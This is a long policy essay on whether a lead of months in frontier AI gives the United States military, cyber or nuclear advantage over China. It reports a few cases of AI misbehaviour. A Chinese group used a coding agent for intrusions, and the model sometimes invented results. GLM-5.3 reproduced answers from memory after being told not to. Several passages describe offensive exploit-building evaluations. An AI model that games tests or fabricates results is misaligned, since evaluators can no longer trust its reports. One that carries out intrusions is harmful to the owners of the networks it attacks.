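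*Against racing to AGI* agrees with Abiri that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. It also points out that a race has a finish line only if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise the losers may eventually catch up. The paper includes the possibility of an intelligence explosion among the arguments for racing. Someone who expects an explosion can accept all of Abiri's evidence and still think the next lead will not close. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet strong enough for an explosion, though their threshold is less than twice their estimate of the current gain.

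Another reply is that China caught up by using American chips and models, and may not always have them. DeepSeek used American-designed Nvidia H800 chips, though Abiri presents its R1 model as proof that better algorithms can overcome a shortage of hardware. The US agencies also say that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If China lost access to both American chips and American models, the record of 2023 to 2025 would be a poor guide to how fast it could follow.

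Ending them would be hard, even setting aside how well chip controls work. According to the agencies, MiniMax redirected its distillation to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. American companies could keep their best models private for longer, but they would lose some of the revenue that pays for their compute. China would still have its own researchers and could still read everything others publish. The reply gives good reason to think the lead would lengthen if access ended, but much less reason to think it would keep growing.

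Even a permanent lead does not necessarily give a country permanent control of any particular capability. If China stayed seven months behind the United States for the next twenty years, it would still match each American advance seven months later. The United States would gain from such a lead only where it could use each advance before China did, or where many short advantages added up to a larger one.

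## Turning better models into stronger armed forces

A better model adds nothing to a country's military power until its forces can rely on it for some task. The time this takes is the country's conversion time. The American lead is six to nine months, so a one-year difference in conversion time between the two countries would matter more than the lead.

### Where the time goes

Turning better models into stronger armed forces has eight parts: access, data, integration, testing, procurement, training, doctrine and production. Some can happen at the same time, so the whole process takes less time than doing them one after another.

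Access means permission to use a model and a way to run it where forces need it. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into weapons or sensors. An enemy would also try to cut the connection early in a war. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases need models that run on the hardware they carry. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA to develop such AI, and the project is still at an early stage.

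The force then has to supply data, connect the model to its existing systems and test it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system people trust in operations. A model that does well on civilian tests, such as summarising company reports, may still fail when an enemy jams its sensors or feeds it false information.

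Procurement turns a successful trial into a funded programme. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief says the budget did not reflect this.

People also have to change how they work. *Foundations of Future Defense*, part of the 2021 report by NSCAI, an American commission on AI and national security, said that most service members used powerful computers only for slides, spreadsheets and email. Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, may need to change too. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, which descends from Napoleon's, is too slow for AI that cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026) describes staffs that collect, compare and interpret information by hand, one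 step after another. If an army speeds up only one of these steps, the commander still has to wait for the slower ones.

Production matters only where the capability needs new hardware, but it can then take longer than everything else.

### Weeks or years

Anthropic and The Cipher Brief disagree by a factor of ten or more about how long it takes to turn a better model into military capability. Anthropic estimates weeks, even for coordinating drone swarms. The Cipher Brief says armed forces take years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms. Neither measures how long any particular system took. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine, and Anthropic does give its estimate of weeks without a worked example.

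Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates a force's first use of AI for a task from later upgrades. The first use requires nearly everything on the list above. After that, the force has the data links, security approvals and trained operators it needs, and can replace the old model with a new one. The Pentagon has ordered its organisations to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release. Dotterrer warns that meeting this target will take computing infrastructure flexible enough for rapid changes of model, but the target is at least conceivable for software already in service.

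In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A better model could improve that work soon after its release. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra cited cyber capabilities first when explaining why a lead of six to nine months matters. Anthropic's timeline of "weeks" seems plausible for upgrades to existing software, but not for swarms that a force has not yet built.

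### When the follower fields first

The leader's period of advantage is the lead plus the rival's conversion time minus the leader's own. The figures below are illustrations, in months.

| Lead | Leader's conversion time | Rival's conversion time | Period of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 | 36 | 7 |
| 7 | 36 | 24 | −5 |
| 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If both forces take three years to adopt the capability, they still field it seven months apart, so slow adoption alone doesn't cancel the lead. The Cipher Brief's conclusion holds only if the rival adopts faster. If the rival takes 24 months, it fields the capability in month 31, five months before the leader does in month 36, despite having been behind in the laboratory.

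Long conversion times make a short lead fragile. If the leader needs 36 months to field a capability, a rival seven months behind can catch up by taking about a fifth less time. If the leader needs only three months, that rival would be four months late even if it could field the capability instantly. A 24-month lead is much safer even when the leader needs 36 months, because the rival would have to do the same work in 12. The main military benefit of a lead of years may be that a country can be slow to adopt AI and still field new capabilities first.

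The formula leaves out two things that favour the follower. First, a rival may not need the same capability. Estes argues that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality. Second, if the leader takes 36 months to get a model into use by its forces, the rival's laboratories will by then have had equally good models for 29 months, during which they could work on countermeasures.

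### Why some armed forces adopt faster

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Money is less of an obstacle when civilian buyers want the same technology, because they share the cost. Organisations change more easily if they experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and are too young to have built up many groups with a stake in the old methods.

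The theory predicts that rich, established powers will be first to adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing organisations, and will become stronger as a result. If an innovation is cheap but requires deep reorganisation, an established power can lose ground to a poorer, more flexible one. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation, which helps to explain why few navies operate them well.

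Frontier AI is an awkward case because it is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. A follower with an open-weight model avoids most of the expense, though it still needs chips to run the model at scale. The outcome then depends more on organisation. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many different weapons possible. If military uses follow easily from commercial AI, he expects them to spread quickly and the first country to gain little. If they need a lot of specialised military work, he expects early adopters to keep more of their advantage. The eight parts of conversion suggest that the second case is common, but the advantage then goes to the first country to do the specialised work, which may not be the one with the best model.

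Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that the procedures and command system around Britain's radar in the Second World War mattered as much as the radar itself. Detecting bombers helped only if someone could send the right fighters to meet them in time.

The US Army has trouble keeping the people who would do this work with AI. It sends selected officers to graduate school and then to technical posts, which takes about four years. Dotterrer, who took part in the programme and thinks well of the training, says that by the time these officers return, they have largely missed the assignments that lead to promotion, and that they do worse than the rest of the force.

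### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military can lose access to the best model even when it belongs to a company in the same country. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two then fell out over terms of use. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut 25 pages of restrictions down to two conditions: no domestic surveillance of Americans, and no fully autonomous weapons without human control. The Pentagon rejected these because it wanted to decide for itself how to use military AI.

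It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the lawsuit's outcome could change this again. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency went on testing Anthropic's Mythos.

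Thirteen months after the contract, military suppliers still did not know whether they could build on the company's models. That is longer than the American lead over China. The loss in model quality was probably smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon and its models are close to Anthropic's. The larger setback is likely to be in integration, because a contractor that has to remove one model and approve another repeats earlier work. Anthropic's two conditions may also have merit even if they slow adoption, since a weapon that attacks the wrong people does not make the armed forces stronger.

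### What is known about Chinese adoption

Those who argue that China turns better AI models into military strength faster than the United States usually point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Dotterrer believes that Chinese institutions are better suited to this than American ones because a commercial technique can enter military use through procurement, then spread through further contracts and experiments with doctrine. The Cipher Brief goes further and claims that China can put its technology companies to work for the military "tomorrow".

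There is less evidence of actual use. Anthropic says that the PLA is buying commercial Chinese models and has deployed DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. The Cipher Brief's example, which comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is DeepSeek's role in modernising the PLA's healthcare system. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, but this reflects American suspicions and is little evidence of what Chinese units are doing.

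Buying a model is also only one step in turning it into military strength. Military-civil fusion should help China with access and procurement, but it helps much less with testing in combat, training or doctrine. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, whereas American staffs have now used AI to plan thousands of real strikes. China may well buy models faster than the United States but learn to use them more slowly. The public evidence doesn't establish which country converts models into military strength faster, and the answer could differ between a drone swarm and a headquarters.

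### What the Gulf War shows about a technological lead

Aschenbrenner's case for the military value of a lead leaves out most of these difficulties because it starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the leading side had already built its technology into its forces. In Situational Awareness, he stresses that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Malkasian (2021) counts 240 coalition dead, about 0.03% of its soldiers, compared with 2–5% in most earlier wars.

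Coalition losses were extraordinarily low, but the Iraqi figures are much less certain. Aschenbrenner gives 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller concludes that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died and that their army was far smaller than the US military maintained. With 3,000 Iraqi dead, the ratio of losses would be roughly 10 to 1, not 70 to 1 or more. The Iraqi army had also shrunk before the ground attack began. Malkasian says the air campaign destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops and armour and that the strength of its divisions fell by 40%.

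In *Victory Misunderstood*, the best-known challenge to the technological explanation, Biddle (1996) argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed the coalition's new weapons to work about as well in battle as they had on the proving ground. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists some of these mistakes, including very poorly prepared defensive positions. A long-range tank sight is much less useful against a tank that is properly dug in and hidden than against one in the open. On Biddle's account, a skilled force with old weapons would not have won with so few losses, and neither would a force with new weapons against a competent enemy.

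Daryl Press, another political scientist, replied that the coalition's technology and its skill would each have been enough. Biddle answered in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that only the two together explain the result. If Press is right, a big enough technological lead can defeat a competent army with few losses, whereas Biddle's account requires the weaker side to fight badly as well. Because the coalition had both advantages, this one war cannot fully settle the question, and it is weak support for Aschenbrenner's claim about technology alone.

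AI might supply skill as well as weapons, so Biddle's argument conflicts less with Aschenbrenner's than it first appears to. A leader with better AI could train its officers better and spot an enemy's mistakes sooner. But a follower whose model was seven months or even two years behind the frontier could probably still use it to find badly placed trenches. If its officers acted on the advice, correcting gross errors of that kind would remove what Biddle thinks made the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided.

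A lead of two or three years in AI also has to become a lead in fielded weapons. Suppose superintelligence does produce ten years of progress in weapon designs each year, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but testing, factories and training let forces field only two years' worth annually. A two-year lead in AI would then put the leader's forces four years ahead, rather than twenty. For the leader to match the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War, AI would have to speed up fielding as much as it speeds up design.

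### Four contests in future warfare

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six colleagues at RAND examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They do not use years of technological lead as a single measure.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that the study accounts for numbers with Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 300 excellent autonomous jets fight 950 simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones would win with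 about 300 left.

Under this law, a rival needs only 41% more aircraft to offset ones that are twice as good. The study also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 better jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less in total.

The law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the jets could catch the drones in two equal groups, one after the other, the jets would win with about 200 left. Better AI might make this possible by finding the first group early and choosing when to attack. The study credits Germany's Me 262 jet with a ninefold advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, and treats that as probably near the limit against a sophisticated opponent. Because this limit is based on 1945 aircraft, someone who expects superintelligence would have little reason to accept it.

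Better AI also helps a force find its enemy, by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The RAND team expects AI to help the hider at least as much. Software could direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and schedule movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and no model can analyse information its sensors never collected. The team also notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that always solves such problems quickly as they grow. This is a weaker argument for the hider, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems.

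Where militaries do get better at finding targets, defenders may gain the most. RAND's separate study of the war in Ukraine finds that constant surveillance, linked to long-range weapons, makes attacking harder for a side that cannot control the air. An American lead in finding targets could therefore strengthen deterrence by denial, for example against an invasion fleet, even if it helped little in an American offensive.

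The RAND team expects armies to keep a mixed system of command, in which senior officers set goals and local units choose how to meet them. Each level knows things the other doesn't, and better AI at headquarters cannot fix that if communications are down. The team also thinks AI could eventually favour cyber defenders by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws.

The study recommends that American forces use AI to exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". A better model could help with each, but a country could do well at all four with a model somewhat behind the frontier. The study concludes that the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best.

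### What factories still limit

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would solve the problem of mass by running robot factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If it did, the leader could have both better weapons and more of them. But someone would have to build the first factories and supply them with machine tools, explosives, motors and electricity. The US Army wants to produce at least a million drones by 2028, but the industry to make them does not yet exist at significant scale. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, so if AI makes cheap, numerous weapons more useful, China gets part of the benefit even though it is behind in models.

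The leader's head start in production equals the length of its lead multiplied by its monthly output. Suppose the leader makes 500 drones of a new type a month and starts seven months before its rival. It will have 3,500 when the rival begins. If the rival makes 1,000 a month, it draws level seven months later, when each side has 7,000, and then moves ahead. With a 24-month lead, the leader would start with 12,000 and the rival would need two years to catch up. A long lead gives the leader time before a rival with more industry overtakes it, but the leader has to use that time to fight, bargain or expand its own factories.

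Software for weapons already in service avoids much of this delay. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so the same number of drones can produce more hits. In a conventional war, a lead of months is most likely to matter through improvements like this. Stockpiles still limit the gains, however. A staff that uses AI to prepare twice as many targets a day also uses up its missiles twice as fast, and then has to wait for more to be made.

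## Cyber operations, where months can matter

Cyber operations avoid most of the steps that slow down other military uses of AI. A hacking model is software, so it needs no factory. Its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and the targets are computers that already exist. Intelligence agencies already employ people who break into networks, and a better model speeds up their work. If both countries can put a new model to use within weeks, the advantage lasts about as long as the lead.

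AI-assisted cyber operations can take little preparation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, mostly with open-source tools. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the results by hand because the model sometimes invented them. The group was using its rival's technology, so a lead in models gives a country exclusive use of a capability only if the developer can keep the other side from using the model.

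### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw, known as a vulnerability.

AISI tested the model that month, and AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports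 that in May a newer version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second simulation in 3 of 10.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that there were around 40 of these organisations, 12 of which Anthropic had named. British intelligence agencies had access through AISI. The programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

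Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was so exceptional. Bruce Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models do, and complains in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic has not released the details needed to check its claims. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the jump in building exploits was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also need exploits, so the gain in building exploits, which has the stronger evidence, may have been worth more to attackers.

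### How long the advantage lasted

Anthropic's lead over its American competitors lasted only weeks, though Chinese models took longer to catch up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

The best public comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In a cyber simulation called The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It finished the simulation once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished six and seven times.

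The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

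The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. The results therefore show what a developer, or a government agency with special access, could do, which is the right basis for comparing two states. They are a poor guide to what criminals can do, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary user, the American models' lead could be much smaller or even reversed. The evaluation was also preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

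In July Drew Dennison, whose company Semgrep tests code for security flaws, told SC Media that open-weight models had not caught up with Mythos at building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

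The dates roughly measure how long only the United States had each capability, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

| Capability | First similar Chinese result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in targeted tests | GLM-5.2, mid-June | about 10 weeks |
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3, 16 July | about 14 weeks |
| Building complete exploits in 12% to 14% of attempts | GLM-5.3, 14 August | about 18 weeks |

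The first row is the weakest. It relies on *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), which reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on narrow detection tasks. Such tests can overstate the ability of a model that remembers the software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

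The second row makes Kimi K3 look better than it was, because one success in ten is worse than three. Its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, implying a lag of five months. Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ too. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag. The American advantage on these tasks therefore probably lasted three to seven months, plus however long Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

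American models had improved again by then. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In November, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the simulated network tasks set by the testing company Vals, and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%. The Chinese model was again cheaper, at $2 to $3 per attack compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

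### What defenders did with the time

Firefox is the clearest success. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says Mozilla made almost 20 times as many repairs to Firefox in April as in an average month of 2025. These figures come from the model's developer, and they do not separate the model's contribution from any extra work by Mozilla's staff. Still, attackers who obtained a similar model in August would have found far fewer easy flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

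Repairs elsewhere went more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's 26,153 findings with its public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, but either number is under 2% of the findings. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the failure, because many findings still awaited human checks, and some would turn out to be harmless or less serious than Claude had rated them. The ledger also evidently leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products,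 since Firefox alone had fixed more than 202. But fewer than one finding in ten had even reached the people who could fix it.

Normal disclosure practice takes up much of a short lead. The software industry generally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install it. A flaw that Anthropic reported six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview could still have been unpatched at its 90-day limit, the week GLM-5.3 came out. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers find machines whose owners have not updated them. Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to turn published browser flaws into a working exploit for about $20.

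A lead of two years would help defenders considerably more, because maintainers would have time to work through the queue and users could replace equipment that no longer receives updates. A lead of a few months mainly benefits organisations that own their code and can update it quickly. Companies that used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For much of the economy, more people to check and install repairs would probably help more than a better model.

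Early access is also hard to share reliably with allies. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, which cut off users in allied countries without warning.

### What an attacker could do with the time

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, was reportedly among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency used the model first on its own systems and then on Microsoft's software. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechRepublic says only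 that the NSA had begun to explore such use.

According to Hindustan Times, officials told The New York Times in August that the agency was looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks were still under way. A recently departed official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament". None of these reports describes a successful operation, so the public evidence shows rapid adoption but not what the United States gained from it.

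If the NSA needed about two months to begin offensive work with Mythos Preview, its advantage lasted roughly ten weeks, until GLM-5.3 appeared with similar exploit-building ability. That assumes Chinese agencies could use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced and had nothing comparable earlier. If they also needed two months, the American advantage would again be about 18 weeks.

A ten-week lead may be enough to matter, because access to a network can outlast the advantage that made it possible. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw can set up other ways to return that still work after the flaw is fixed. Chinese hackers had already penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American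 infrastructure. A lead of a few months could then have left footholds that American defenders would spend years looking for.

Unused flaws are less durable, because someone else may find them or an update may remove them by accident. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. As more people search with similar models, secret flaws will probably become useless sooner.

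Expiry limits how much an attacker can gain by stockpiling flaws during a long lead. Suppose an agency finds 20 useful flaws a month and 10% of its stock expires every month. It would hold about 69 after four months and 184 after two years, so a lead six times as long would produce less than three times the stock. It could never hold more than 200. The rates are invented, but any steady rate of expiry sets a ceiling. Footholds may accumulate for longer, at least until the defender has models good enough to help find them.

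Real networks also have defenders, unlike AISI's simulations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. That assessment came just before Mythos Preview, so it may be out of date. But The Last Ones does not penalize models for setting off alarms, and Kimi K3's one success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it initial access. None of these results comes close to showing that a model could disable a nuclear command system.

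A country that finds a software flaw also has to choose between using it for attack and getting it fixed. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, the repair protects American offices and any Chinese offices that use the same software. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can use it against China, but American computers remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. A country with better models finds more flaws, but it still cannot get the full benefit of each one for both attack and defence.

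### Why secret capabilities make poor threats

To deter by punishment, a government has to convince its adversary that it can do serious harm. It can parade a missile without making the missile less useful, but if it names a power network that it has entered, the owner will look for the intruders and close the way in. A cyber threat therefore has to stay vague, and the adversary may not believe it. The government may not be sure it can carry out the threat either, since a routine update could have removed its access.

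Published tests partly avoid this problem by showing a general ability without revealing any particular target. After Mythos Preview appeared, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". A rival that takes such results seriously may act more cautiously, but it may also spend more on its own models and defences, and within months it may have a model that does as well on the same test.

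A lead seems more useful for deterrence by denial, because a defender can announce that it has repaired its systems without undoing the repairs. But denial deters only if the attacker expects to fail against most of the targets it cares about, and a well-defended browser does little for a water company with default passwords. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and exposed services. A country can fix most of these weaknesses with models several months behind the frontier, provided somebody does the work.

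## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country whose AI helped it win conventional battles and break into networks would still have to fear its rival's nuclear weapons. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, called second-strike capability, so the number of weapons a country owns matters less than the number that would survive and still receive orders. The United States therefore divides its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

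This capability limits what even a much richer state can demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea. Yet the United States can rarely make Russia or North Korea give way on what they care about most, such as their territory or the survival of their regimes. In such disputes, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war has the advantage, even if it is much poorer. Faster economic growth from AI would not change that.

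Nuclear weapons protect only what a government might plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal in regional conflicts even if every nuclear arsenal stayed secure. But to dictate terms on vital matters, the leader would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate.

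A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The attacker could also try to block launch orders or shoot down any missiles the rival still fires.

### The argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make a disarming strike practical. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks such strikes have been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The country leading in AI could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once.

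His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles, so it cannot keep up. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender needs to spend only ten cents for each dollar, and the rival can no longer restore deterrence by building more missiles.

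The example assumes a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The rival would still spend less than the defender if stopping each warhead took several interceptors, or if each missile carried several warheads.

The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival seven months behind would soon have AI good enough to make its own missiles cheaper. If its costs also fell tenfold, the ratio would return to its starting value. The leader's cost advantage would then last only about as long as its lead in AI, unless the leader could use its AI to make weapons cheaper much faster than the rival could.

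### Silos

Silos are easy to find because they never move, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Better guidance made such accuracy possible decades ago. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer essay on the subject, describes a secret American study from 1983 that concluded that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

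The main protection for missiles in silos is now launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten, leaving leaders very little time to decide whether to launch. That threat does not depend much on AI, and Pimpale considers overcoming launch on warning the part of defeating deterrence that needs AI least.

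He also argues that accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, cutting the deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But the lower figure applies only if the strike works. If some of the rival's missiles reached the attacker's cities, the total could be in the millions again.

### Mobile launchers

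Crews can hide truck-mounted missile launchers in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and move them at night or under cloud. Finding these launchers is a promising use of AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and publicly available pictures of Chinese launchers at parades in Beijing could help train AI to recognize them. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude.

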